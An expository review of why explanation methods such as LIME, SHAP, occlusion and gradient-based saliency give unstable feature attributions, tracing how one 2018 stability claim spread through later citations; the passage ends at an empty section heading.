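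Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics agree on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On image data, with faithfulness, stability and complexity metrics taken together, they usually did for KernelSHAP, but only in about 27% of cases for occlusion. An evaluation of occlusion with a single metric could therefore rank it almost anywhere. Three of the six stability metrics, the relative ones, share a numerator, so they will often rise and fall together. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences between methods. The most stable of 17 methods may be barely ahead of the next one, and may still name a different leading feature whenever the input changes a little.

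## Where does the claim that perturbation methods are less stable come from?

The claim goes back to *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, a 2018 workshop paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Its main finding was that most popular methods are unstable, whether they use perturbations or gradients. The comparison between the two takes up half a sentence in the closing discussion, where Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call perturbation-based methods "(unsurprisingly) more prone to instability than their gradient-based counterparts", without explaining why this is unsurprising.

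They give two reasons for wanting explanations to be stable. An explanation that is meant to be valid around an input has to stay roughly constant there. And anyone who uses an explanation to make predictions, such as how an extra $1,000 of income would affect a loan application, needs it to hold for inputs close to the original. Both reasons assume that an explanation describes a neighbourhood of inputs, so they matter less for an applicant who only wants to know why this one application failed.

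Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, where the noise matters for some pictures and not for others. Someone debugging the classifier probably wants to see the noise in the explanation, but someone trying to understand the objects does not, and may need an explanation even more stable than the model. By their account, a high instability score is therefore not always a fault, although their experiments do not separate the two purposes.

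### The experiments

The study tested seven methods. LIME, SHAP and occlusion are perturbation-based. The gradient-based methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed, until every pixel has a share. In most experiments, the study searched for the input that gave the largest local Lipschitz estimate, letting each feature change by at most 0.1.

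The first experiment used synthetic data with only two features. It applied LIME and SHAP to neighbouring points for two models trained on these data, a linear classifier and a small neural network. Both methods gave steady scores for the linear classifier. For the neural network, the scores changed considerably between some neighbours, and the two methods' scores often conflicted. Since only the model differed, at least part of the variation depends on the model, and a faithful explanation of a more irregular model should vary more.

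Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola next tested random forests trained on standard tabular datasets, again with only LIME and SHAP. They show one record from the Boston housing data for which the largest ratio they found was 6.98 with SHAP and 18.17 with LIME. The two inputs in each pair were extremely close, but a random forest's output changes in steps, so even a tiny change in the input can change the prediction. Some of the change in the explanation may then be correct.

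The COMPAS example used logistic regression instead. The worst pair of real records had a ratio of 3.63 with SHAP and 0.67 with LIME, which reverses the order in the Boston example. Two examples are not enough to rank LIME and SHAP, but they suggest that two perturbation-based methods can behave quite differently on the same data.

The most important experiment for comparing the two families used a convolutional network that classifies small pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to one digit three times. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations did, dramatically so for LIME and occlusion. They then ran the worst-case search on many digits. Every method was significantly affected, LIME most of all. They attributed LIME's greater sensitivity to its building explanations from a few superpixels,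 a reason that is specific to LIME and not general to perturbation methods.

The last experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but covered only a few images because each search was so slow on these larger images. The published example is a photograph of a bull mastiff, explained with the plain gradient. The search found an altered copy that a person could hardly tell from the original. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the two saliency maps were very different. This is good evidence that gradient explanations can be unstable, and no evidence that they are more stable than perturbation-based ones.

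### How much the design supports

Only the MNIST experiment compared perturbation methods with gradient methods, and it used one network and one kind of image. The two-feature, tabular and COMPAS experiments included no gradient method, and the published ImageNet example included no perturbation method.

Even there, the difference may come mostly from LIME. The clearest numbers are in a companion paper from the same year. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used the same measure to promote a type of network with explanations built in. On their poster for that paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the ratio of explanation change to input change for one noisy picture of a seven:

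| Method | Family | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 0.91 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient | 1.35 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | 1.36 |
| Plain gradient | Gradient | 1.45 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 1.66 |
| LIME | Perturbation | 6.23 |

Occlusion is only 14% above the plain gradient, while LIME is more than four times as high. One digit is weak evidence, but without LIME there would hardly be a gap between the perturbation and gradient methods.

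SHAP is missing from this list and from the poster's plot of overall MNIST results. The matching plot for tabular data includes SHAP and LIME but no gradient method. In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola nevertheless conclude that small changes have a drastic effect on most methods, "particularly LIME and SHAP". Neither plot compares SHAP with a gradient method, so neither directly supports the idea that SHAP is less stable.

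Scale is another problem, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report rescaling the scores before comparing methods. If LIME's scores for the noisy seven were about four times as large overall as the plain gradient's, the two methods would be equally stable in relative terms. We should also expect large values from LIME on images, because its maps normally give every pixel in a superpixel the same coefficient. If Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured such maps, a change of 0.1 in the coefficient of a 50-pixel patch would count 50 times, giving a total change of $0.1\sqrt{50} \approx 0.7$.

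The unscaled ratio can also differ between methods that are all correct. For a model with one input $x$ and output $3x$, the plain gradient is 3 everywhere, so its ratio is 0. Gradient times input gives $3x$, as do Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP if they use a baseline of 0, so the ratio for all four is 3. The ratios differ because the plain gradient reports a slope and the other four methods report a contribution, and those four include both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods.

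Researchers now often rescale saliency maps before measuring how much they change. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) and *FRInGe* (2026) both divide each map by its length. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns against dividing by the largest score in the map, because the maximum itself varies erratically and adds noise to the comparison.

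Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, object to the local Lipschitz estimate itself. It has no upper limit and applies to one input at a time, so they consider it unsuitable as a single measure of a method's stability. They start instead from "astuteness", which is the probability that two inputs within a distance $r$ of each other have explanations no more than $\lambda$ times that distance apart:

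$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\big(\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\big|\; \lVert x - x' \rVert \le r\big)$$

Astuteness always lies between 0 and 1 and covers the whole dataset. But it depends on $\lambda$, so Simpson and colleagues propose a version that does not require choosing a value. With a fixed $\lambda$, astuteness does not solve the problem of scale either, since multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten.

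Two other features of the 2018 design push in opposite directions. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP, 40 explanations against 200, would tend to understate their instability. (In the companion paper, only LIME had the smaller budget.)

Random variation makes LIME and SHAP look less stable, because the search counts it as a response to the input. In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used only 100 samples per explanation for LIME and SHAP. The workshop paper gives no number. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it would be about seven times as large with 100 samples as with the 5,000 that Ribeiro and colleagues used in their timing test of LIME. A simple control would have been to explain the unchanged digit twice. If LIME's scores had changed nearly as much between those two runs as they did after the noise was added, most of its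 apparent sensitivity to the input would have been sampling error.

Readers can't tell from the published results which of these effects was larger. The workshop paper presents its overall results as plots, with no table of values. It gives the number of test points sampled from each tabular dataset as 200 in the text but 100 in the plot's caption. The evidence does support the narrower claim that, on one digit classifier, LIME's unscaled scores changed more than those of the gradient-based methods. This still matters because LIME is widely used.

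### How the claim spread

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of uncertainty in LIME, cites Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola carefully. This early citation credits them only with showing that LIME can be stable on linear models but is not always stable on nonlinear ones, and makes no comparison with gradient methods.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023), from a 2021 workshop on AI in finance, went further by crediting the 2018 paper with demonstrating that LIME and SHAP are "considerably more non-robust than the gradient-based saliency methods". The original conclusion does not include the word "considerably" or mention SHAP by name. The survey's summary table also puts the whole 2018 paper in one row, which combines random forests and neural networks, tabular and image data, and both types of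 method. A reader would naturally assume that the tabular tests had included the gradient methods.

Mishra and colleagues also write that all the studies of input changes ensure that the model's predictions stay the same or nearly the same. The formula in the 2018 paper doesn't require this, although the probabilities stay nearly constant in its image examples. Mishra and colleagues do point out that most research on stability has used neural networks and images, and they call for more tests of LIME and SHAP on financial data.

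A different problem appears in the paper by Agarwal and colleagues that proved a simplified LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same scores. In their introduction, they cite five studies as demonstrations that explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP may change drastically after very small changes to the input. The classification by Mishra and colleagues makes it possible to check what those five studies tested:

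| Study cited | Methods tested | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Gradient-type | Input |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Gradient-type | Input |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Gradient-type | Model |
| Slack and colleagues | LIME and SHAP | Model |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Both families | Input |

Only the 2018 workshop paper tested what the sentence describes. The studies by Ghorbani and by Dombrowski are evidence that gradient explanations are fragile, which if anything counts against the idea that they are the more stable family. Yeh and colleagues had already correctly described Ghorbani's work as being about gradient-based explanations. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network with a randomly initialised one to see whether the saliency maps changed, so a change was the desirable result. In their next sentence, Agarwal and colleagues themselves describe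 that study as being about gradient-based methods. The mistake does not affect their proofs, but it makes one small experiment look like five supporting studies.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) presents the claim as settled fact, describing perturbation-based methods as "empirically worse" at giving consistent explanations after small changes to the input. It supports this with a single citation. The same sentence treats the two families as equivalent on average, but Agarwal and colleagues proved this only for SmoothGrad and their simplified version of LIME.

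*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives a different origin for the instability of LIME and SHAP, crediting the first proof to a study that built a model to hide its bias from both methods. That study showed that someone who controls the model can manipulate its explanations. This is a serious weakness, but a method that has it could still give nearly identical scores to any two similar applicants.

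## Why do perturbation-based explanations vary?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola called the instability of perturbation-based methods unsurprising but gave no reason. The most likely reason is that LIME and KernelSHAP usually estimate their scores from a random sample of perturbed inputs, so a second run on the same input gives slightly different scores. Poor rerun stability also harms input stability. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) note in *Shaping Up SHAP* that a method must give similar explanations each time it is run on one input before it can give similar explanations for two similar inputs.

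Some of the variation is not random. LIME's scores also depend on settings that have no agreed correct value and, for images, on how an algorithm divides the picture into patches.

### Random variants in LIME

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain a single prediction 100 times, from a random forest of 500 trees for breast-cancer data. In each run, LIME drew 1,000 variants of the same record and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. The other two places went to different features in different runs.

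The way LIME chooses features can turn small sampling errors into a different list of features. LIME usually uses LASSO, a kind of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. A common way of computing LASSO adds features one at a time, each time picking the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the model's output that earlier features have not accounted for. When two features have nearly equal correlations, which one enters depends on the random variants, and that choice changes what remains for the next step. A weak feature whose coefficient might vary between 0.04 and 0.05 without this selection might instead score 0.05 in one run and be missing from the next.

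The version of LIME for tables has a further random step. LIME sorts numerical values into bins, such as income bands, and describes each variant by its bins. But the model takes an actual income as input, so LIME draws one at random from within the band. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists this as an extra source of instability. It does not arise for text or images, where LIME only has to delete a word or grey out a patch.

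LIME is sometimes steadier than this. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 50 runs on each of two COMPAS records picked nearly the same five features every time, including age, race and the number of earlier offences. For one newsgroup message, all 100 runs picked the same three words. Presumably a few features dominated in these cases, so the sampling error was too small to reorder them. Results for images can also be fairly steady. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with each image divided into the same patches every time. Agreement on the ranking of the ten highest-scored patches averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs.

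### Coalitions and background data in SHAP

KernelSHAP samples coalitions, the subsets of features that it treats as present. Kelodjou and colleagues work through a case with 15 features, which form 32,766 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. With a budget of 1,200 coalitions, KernelSHAP first includes the 30 in which just one feature is present or just one is absent, then the 210 in which two are present or two are absent. It draws the remaining 960 at random from the other 32,526.

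Two runs therefore share 240 coalitions and few others. Under KernelSHAP's weighting formula, the shared coalitions have the largest individual weights but only about half of the total weight. The other half depends on a sample of roughly 3% of the remaining coalitions. Kelodjou and colleagues explained one record from a dataset of dried beans three times, limiting each explanation to four features, and did not get the same four each time.

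With few features, this source of randomness disappears because KernelSHAP can evaluate every subset. Eight features have 256 subsets, and ten have 1,024. The scores can still vary if each run draws new background data.

The linear credit model from earlier, in which each $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the output, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000. The average income in 100 randomly drawn records then has a standard error of $3,000, which gives the income score a standard error of 0.03. For the applicant whose income score was −0.17, two runs could easily give −0.14 and −0.20, even though the model is linear and every coalition is included.

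Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how background size affects the variance of SHAP scores on hospital data. They trained a neural network to predict deaths among 44,918 intensive-care admissions, then drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes. They used DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP that passes differences from the background backward through the network. It does not sample coalitions, so only the background changed between runs. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 records cut the variance of the scores for age from 153 to 11, and most other variables showed a similar fall. Sampling theory predicts about a tenfold reduction for this increase in size.

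The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues found that the most and least important variables kept their ranks more consistently than those in the middle. They also found that the exact order still shifted with 1,000 records, ten times the number that the official SHAP documentation suggests is enough.

### LIME's idea of "nearby"

Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable, but someone still has to choose the kernel width, which sets how quickly a variant loses weight as it gets further from the original. Take a model with one input and the output $x - x^3$, and explain it at $x = 0$. The output rises there but falls further out. If there are many evenly spread variants and their weights follow a normal curve with standard deviation $s$, the best-fitting line has the slope

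$$\frac{E[x(x - x^3)]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{s^2 - 3s^4}{s^2} = 1 - 3s^2$$

With $s = 0.1$ the slope is 0.97, and with $s = 1$ it is −2. Each slope is correct for its neighbourhood, but the two would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether increasing $x$ raises the output.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that LIME's coefficients for tables can change sign as the kernel width changes, which it calls "a worrying phenomenon". At very small widths, all the coefficients shrink to zero. The paper recommends a large width and describes LIME's default as satisfactory. A large width avoids the range where signs change, but it also averages over more of the model, so the explanation becomes less local.

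The choice of kernel width matters most near a decision boundary. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) illustrates this with a model in which a band of one class lies between two regions of another. Well inside a region, LIME gave similar scores with a narrow and a wide kernel, but near the edge of the band the scores differed significantly. Applicants who narrowly miss a loan are close to such a boundary, and they are probably the ones who most want to know what to change. *Green LIME* (2025) says that the right width is still under discussion and that it is difficult, if not impossible, to set one sensibly without knowing the shape of the model's decision surface.

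The spread of the variants has a similar effect. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* tests LIME on artificial data where a decision tree divides the inputs into regions and different features matter in each. With LIME's default spread, which matches the spread of the training data, 100 runs mostly picked the features that separate the regions. In one region, cutting the spread to a tenth recovered the three features that determined the outcome there. LIME's explanations with the default spread were fairly consistent, but they described the whole dataset instead of the point being explained.

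### Superpixels

For images, LIME scores superpixels, which a segmentation algorithm finds before sampling starts. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) points out that even the number of superpixels depends on the image and the algorithm. If a little noise moves the border between two superpixels, the pixels along that border switch from one coefficient to another. A pixel's score might drop from 0.40 to 0.05 even though the model treats both versions of the image identically.

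*LIMEcraft* (2021) attributes LIME's sensitivity to image noise to this automatic step. That would help explain the 2018 result on handwritten digits, but the experiment does not separate the effect of moving patches from that of random sampling. Reusing the original patches to explain the noisy copy could test this.

Changing the segmentation algorithm also changes the explanation. In a study of biological images, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), adjusting the settings of LIME's standard segmentation algorithm improved the explanations by 36.55% on the study's own measure. An older algorithm also performed better than the unadjusted standard algorithm, but its results varied a lot between images.

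Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) describe *SAM* as the first systematic study of how explanations change with settings. They used 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers, two of them trained to resist small pixel changes. When they changed only LIME's random seed, the resulting maps had an average structural similarity of 0.56 to 0.71, depending on the classifier. Identical maps would score 1.

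Bansal and colleagues also compared the effect of changing the seed with that of changing the number of superpixels, using an accuracy score that measures how quickly the prediction recovers as the highest-scored pixels are put back into a blank image. Changing the number of superpixels moved this score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. This ratio exaggerates the difference for any single picture because they first averaged the score over all 1,735 photographs. Averaging over that many shrinks independent random errors by a factor of about 42, but the effect of having larger or smaller superpixels does not cancel out in the same way.

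SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, is also sensitive to its settings. When Bansal and colleagues changed the number of noisy copies it uses, the maps' similarity averaged 0.64 on one ordinary classifier and 0.79 on the other. On the two classifiers trained to resist noise, SmoothGrad's similarity rose above 0.96, but LIME's reached only about 0.7. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this training protects against changes to single pixels but not against greying out whole patches.

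### Methods without random draws

Some perturbation-based methods involve no chance at all:

- Occlusion covers every position in turn, so it gives the same map each time.
- Exact Shapley values use every coalition, and are fixed once the background data are fixed.
- TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees and forests, calculates its scores from the structure of the trees without sampling coalitions. It too gives the same scores every time if the background stays the same.

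These methods give the same map on every rerun, but the map still depends on their settings. In occlusion, the main setting is the patch size. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background and got empty maps with patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels, because covering so little of the ball hardly affected the prediction. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. On the photographs, maps made with patches of 5 to 53 pixels had an average similarity of 0.62 to 0.82 with the map from a 29-pixel patch. On some classifiers, this is no higher than the similarity between LIME maps made with different seeds, although the change in settings is much larger. Changing a 53-pixel patch by one pixel gave a similarity of 0.92 to 0.99.

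### When two scores are close

Sampling error matters most when two features have similar scores. Suppose that the true scores are 0.10 and 0.09 and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the estimated gap averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.0141$. A run puts the features in the wrong order whenever the estimated gap falls below zero:

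$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.01}{0.0141}\right) \approx 0.24$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Drawing four times as many samples halves the standard error, which cuts the probability to about 8%. Drawing sixteen times as many cuts it to 0.2%. If the true scores are equal, either order is equally likely no matter how many samples the method draws.

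Two runs disagree more often than a single run is wrong, because either run can be wrong. In this example, they disagree about 36% of the time, or 14% with four times as many samples.

In practice, the errors in two features' scores are seldom independent. The formula Zhou and colleagues use for the variance of the gap between two scores includes their covariance, so the features swap order less often when their errors tend to move together and more often when the errors move in opposite directions. KernelSHAP tends to produce opposite errors when the background is fixed, because its scores must add up to a fixed total and an overestimate for one feature must be offset by underestimates elsewhere. If the two features in the example were the only ones, their errors would be exact opposites and 31% of runs would put them in the wrong order.

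Conti and colleagues use similar reasoning to decide whether a ranking is dependable. On their scale from 0 to 1, the score distributions of the two features would be 0.55 apart, or 0.81 with four times the samples, both below the 0.9 they require. For normal curves of equal width, a separation of 0.9 means that about 3% of runs would put the two features in the wrong order.

### Reruns of SHAP on real data

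Hwang and colleagues measured how often SHAP's top features change in practice. They trained five kinds of model on four tabular datasets, using one seed to control model training and another to control which 100 background records SHAP drew. They chose 100 because SHAP's tutorials commonly use that number. With the model fixed, they explained each test record under five background seeds, which gives ten pairs of explanations per record. They also retrained the model while keeping SHAP's seed fixed.

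The explanations looked very stable when judged by the distance between their lists of scores. The share of pairs above the random baseline rounded to 0% for every dataset and model in the main comparison. The rankings were much less stable. The following figures are for KernelSHAP and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different leading feature |
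|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Hwang and colleagues describe the top-three figures as the share of pairs whose distance is above a random baseline. This is a low threshold, because replacing one of the three features already produces a distance of 0.5, and the baseline was lower than that (0.298 for German Credit). A pair therefore counted as above the baseline whenever the two runs produced different sets of features, but not when they only ordered the same three differently.

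On German Credit and Diabetes, most of the changes were around third place, and the leading feature usually stayed the same. Explanations were much less stable on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers who fall seriously behind on their payments. For 67.7% of its test records, the five runs did not all agree on the leading feature. In the two-feature example, a disagreement rate of 42.9% would require a gap of only about 0.7 standard errors. Hwang and colleagues likewise suggest that many features have small, similar scores, so slight changes reorder them, but they did not measure the gaps within individual explanations.

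One German Credit applicant is an extreme example of how much explanations can vary between runs. The model gave a 94% probability that this person was a bad credit risk. In one run, the main factors were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another they were savings, the checking account and credit history. Over five runs, existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. The typical applicant in that dataset, by contrast, had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

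A model's confidence in a prediction is a poor guide to whether rerunning the explanation will give a similar result. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with a probability of at least 90% or at most 10%, to uncertain ones, with a probability between 40% and 60%. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but the confident ones also had rank differences that approached or exceeded the baseline. On Give Me Some Credit, several models had larger rank differences for the confident predictions than for the uncertain ones.

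Larger backgrounds helped, but less than in the two-feature example. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records reduced top-three changes on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%, whereas the same sixteenfold increase in samples would reduce disagreement between runs in the example from 36% to under 1%. A top-three list depends on several close comparisons between features, and some of the true gaps may be almost zero.

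Using the full training set as the background reduced the changes on Diabetes to roughly zero. On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks. With the background fixed, these remaining changes probably came from coalition sampling, because German Credit's 16 features have 65,536 subsets and the budget was 1,024. The other three datasets have few enough features for the budget to cover every subset. Hwang and colleagues warn that setting the seed for coalition sampling had no effect when KernelSHAP used only some of the subsets, so they do not attribute all of the variation to the background.

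The problem grows with more features. On heart-rhythm data with 278 features, where SHAP reported only ten non-zero scores per record, the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs. Both the background and the coalitions could vary in that test, so it does not show which mattered more.

In the comparison of seeds, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small datasets, but the background mattered more on the two large ones. Hwang and colleagues caution that the ten pairs for each record are not independent, because they share runs, and that exceeding a baseline is not a test of statistical significance. The raw frequencies, such as the 42.9%, do not depend on how the baselines were set.

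SHAP looked much steadier in the 50-run study by Conti and colleagues, where its scores hardly varied on two of the four datasets. On the other two, with a random forest, SHAP's dependable ranking was at least as long as LIME's for 74% and 96% of records. Results were similar for three other kinds of model.

The two studies are compatible, because Conti and colleagues used the same background data for both methods and apparently kept it fixed between runs. Both studies included a diabetes dataset. For Conti and colleagues, it was one of two datasets where they saw hardly any variation, but in the other study, which drew 100 new background records per run, the top three features changed in 30% of pairs. The models also differed, but the background is the more likely explanation. Readers of a claim that SHAP is stable need to know whether the test redrew the background, since a bank that draws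 a new sample for each explanation will not get the stability that Conti and colleagues measured.

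## Why do gradient-based explanations vary?

The plain gradient gives the same scores every time it is run on the same input, but the scores can differ sharply between two almost identical inputs. The gradient measures the slope of the model's output, and the slope can change a lot while the output hardly changes.

A model with one input is enough to show this. Let its output be

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$$

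The second term never shifts the output by more than 0.01, so the graph looks like a straight line with a faint ripple. But the slope is $1 + \cos(100x)$, which swings between 0 and 2. From $x = 0$ to $x = 0.0314$ the output rises by only 0.03, while the plain gradient falls from 2 to 0.

Integrated Gradients is much steadier here. With one feature and a baseline of 0, completeness makes the feature's score equal to the output, so the score also changes by only 0.03. With many features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so individual scores can change a lot if the changes cancel out.

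### Curvature and kinks

The second derivative measures how fast a slope changes, which is roughly what people mean by curvature. In the example it reaches 100, although the average slope is about 1. For a model with many features, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, $H$. If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient of the class score $S$ changes by approximately

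$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The Hessian is zero inside each linear piece, so the formula predicts no change in the gradient, but the gradient does change at the boundaries between pieces, and only there. A large network has many of these boundaries, and a small step in the input may cross many of them.

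To study this with calculus, researchers often replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

With $\beta = 100$, softplus stays within 0.007 of the ReLU, but its slope rises smoothly from 0.12 to 0.88 between $x = -0.02$ and $x = 0.02$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the slope change more gradually.

### How far a map can move

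Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much these effects matter in practice. They took 512 photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, and explained them with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network. They then searched for barely visible changes to each photograph that would alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label.

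The changes shifted the explanations from all three methods but had little effect on the network's confidence. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to shift, which fits with how it averages gradients along a path.

Even random noise had an effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This sounds worse than it looks. Their appendix adds that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so much of the reshuffling was probably among neighbouring pixels. (Two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a 224-by-224 image would share about 2%.)

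Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of inputs. They analyse a very simple model, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, which adds up weighted features and passes the total through a curve $g$. The relative change in the score of every feature is

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

If each feature can change by up to $\epsilon$, then $w \cdot \delta$ can be as large as $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For $d$ equal weights that form a vector of length 1, this sum is $\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so the largest relative change is 7 times as large. In line with this, explanations for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset were harder to change than those for full-sized photographs.

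In the simple model, however, the formula is the same for every feature, so all the scores grow or shrink in proportion and their ranking stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale each map before comparing, which would remove this change in scores entirely. A ranking can change only if the model has several units that bend in different places, as any real network does.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing in advance what the new map should look like. They could give a picture of a dog almost the same explanation as a picture of a cat, or make the map spell out a sentence. The main experiment tested 100 photographs per method on the VGG-16 network, using six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and two other methods that work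 backwards through the network. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the list of class probabilities was about 0.001.

They report similar results on three more networks and on CIFAR-10, though they tested those networks only with the plain gradient and CIFAR-10 only with layer-wise relevance propagation.

One explanation for why the plain gradient varies is geometric. Inputs with the same model output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small change to the input can turn the gradient while the output stays the same. A contour line on a hiking map works in a similar way. It joins points of equal height, and the steepest way up is always at right angles to it. Where the line bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the uphill direction but keeps the hiker at the same height.

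For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on this turning. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at input $p$, rescaled to length 1, and let $d(p, p_0)$ be the distance between two inputs measured along the surface. Then, as long as the original gradient does not get too close to zero,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest bend in the area and $C$ depends on the network's weights. On a circular contour of radius 0.1, for example, the bend is $1/0.1 = 10$. Moving 0.1 along the circle turns the gradient by 57 degrees, which changes $n$ by 0.96, just under the limit of 1.

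The theorem guarantees stability where the surface bends gently. It doesn't show that explanations must be unstable where the limit is high, and it gives no limit for a ReLU network, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. The evidence that real maps change comes from the experiments. The theorem does explain why, in practice, computing the explanation with a small $\beta$ makes it harder to manipulate.

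Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network, because the plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. That is reasonable, but it doesn't much help a doctor who reads the map as showing which part of a scan led to the diagnosis, because the sensitivity at one exact image may not show that.

### When the baseline moves

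Some gradient-based scores depend on how the data are recorded. In the linear credit model, each $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the output, so gradient times input gives an applicant earning $28,000 a score of $28 \times 0.01 = 0.28$. If the bank instead records each income as a difference from the average of $45,000, and raises the model's constant term by 0.45 to compensate, every applicant gets the same output as before. But this applicant's recorded income, in thousands, is now −17, so the score becomes −0.17 and income appears to count against the applicant.

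Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this on handwritten digits. They recoded the pixels from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, and adjusted the constant $b$ in each first-layer unit so that nothing further along in the network changed:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $m$ is the shift. The plain gradient stayed the same because it depends only on slopes, but the maps from gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation changed. SmoothGrad, which can average the maps of any of these methods, gave different results whenever the underlying method's maps changed.

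For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the baseline. The map changed with a baseline of zero but not with a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, because the shift lowered that value along with all the others. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the digits by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, and the maps changed for every baseline they tried. They could even make the pattern appear in the explanation.

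This weakness lies more in the rules for choosing a baseline than in the formula for Integrated Gradients. If the baseline receives the same shift as the data, then $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$ and the scores stay the same, whatever the pattern of the shift. A baseline that must be plain black can't include a checkerboard shift, but one that started as an actual image and was recoded with the data could. Patterned shifts occur in practice, for example when a developer subtracts the average training image from every picture. In the credit example, zero meant no income before the shift and average income after it, so the two scores compare the applicant with different people. Occlusion would have the same problem if it always replaced a removed feature with 0.

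Kindermans and colleagues also show a photograph for which, without any recoding, two baselines produce visibly different maps from Integrated Gradients.

### Corrupted medical images

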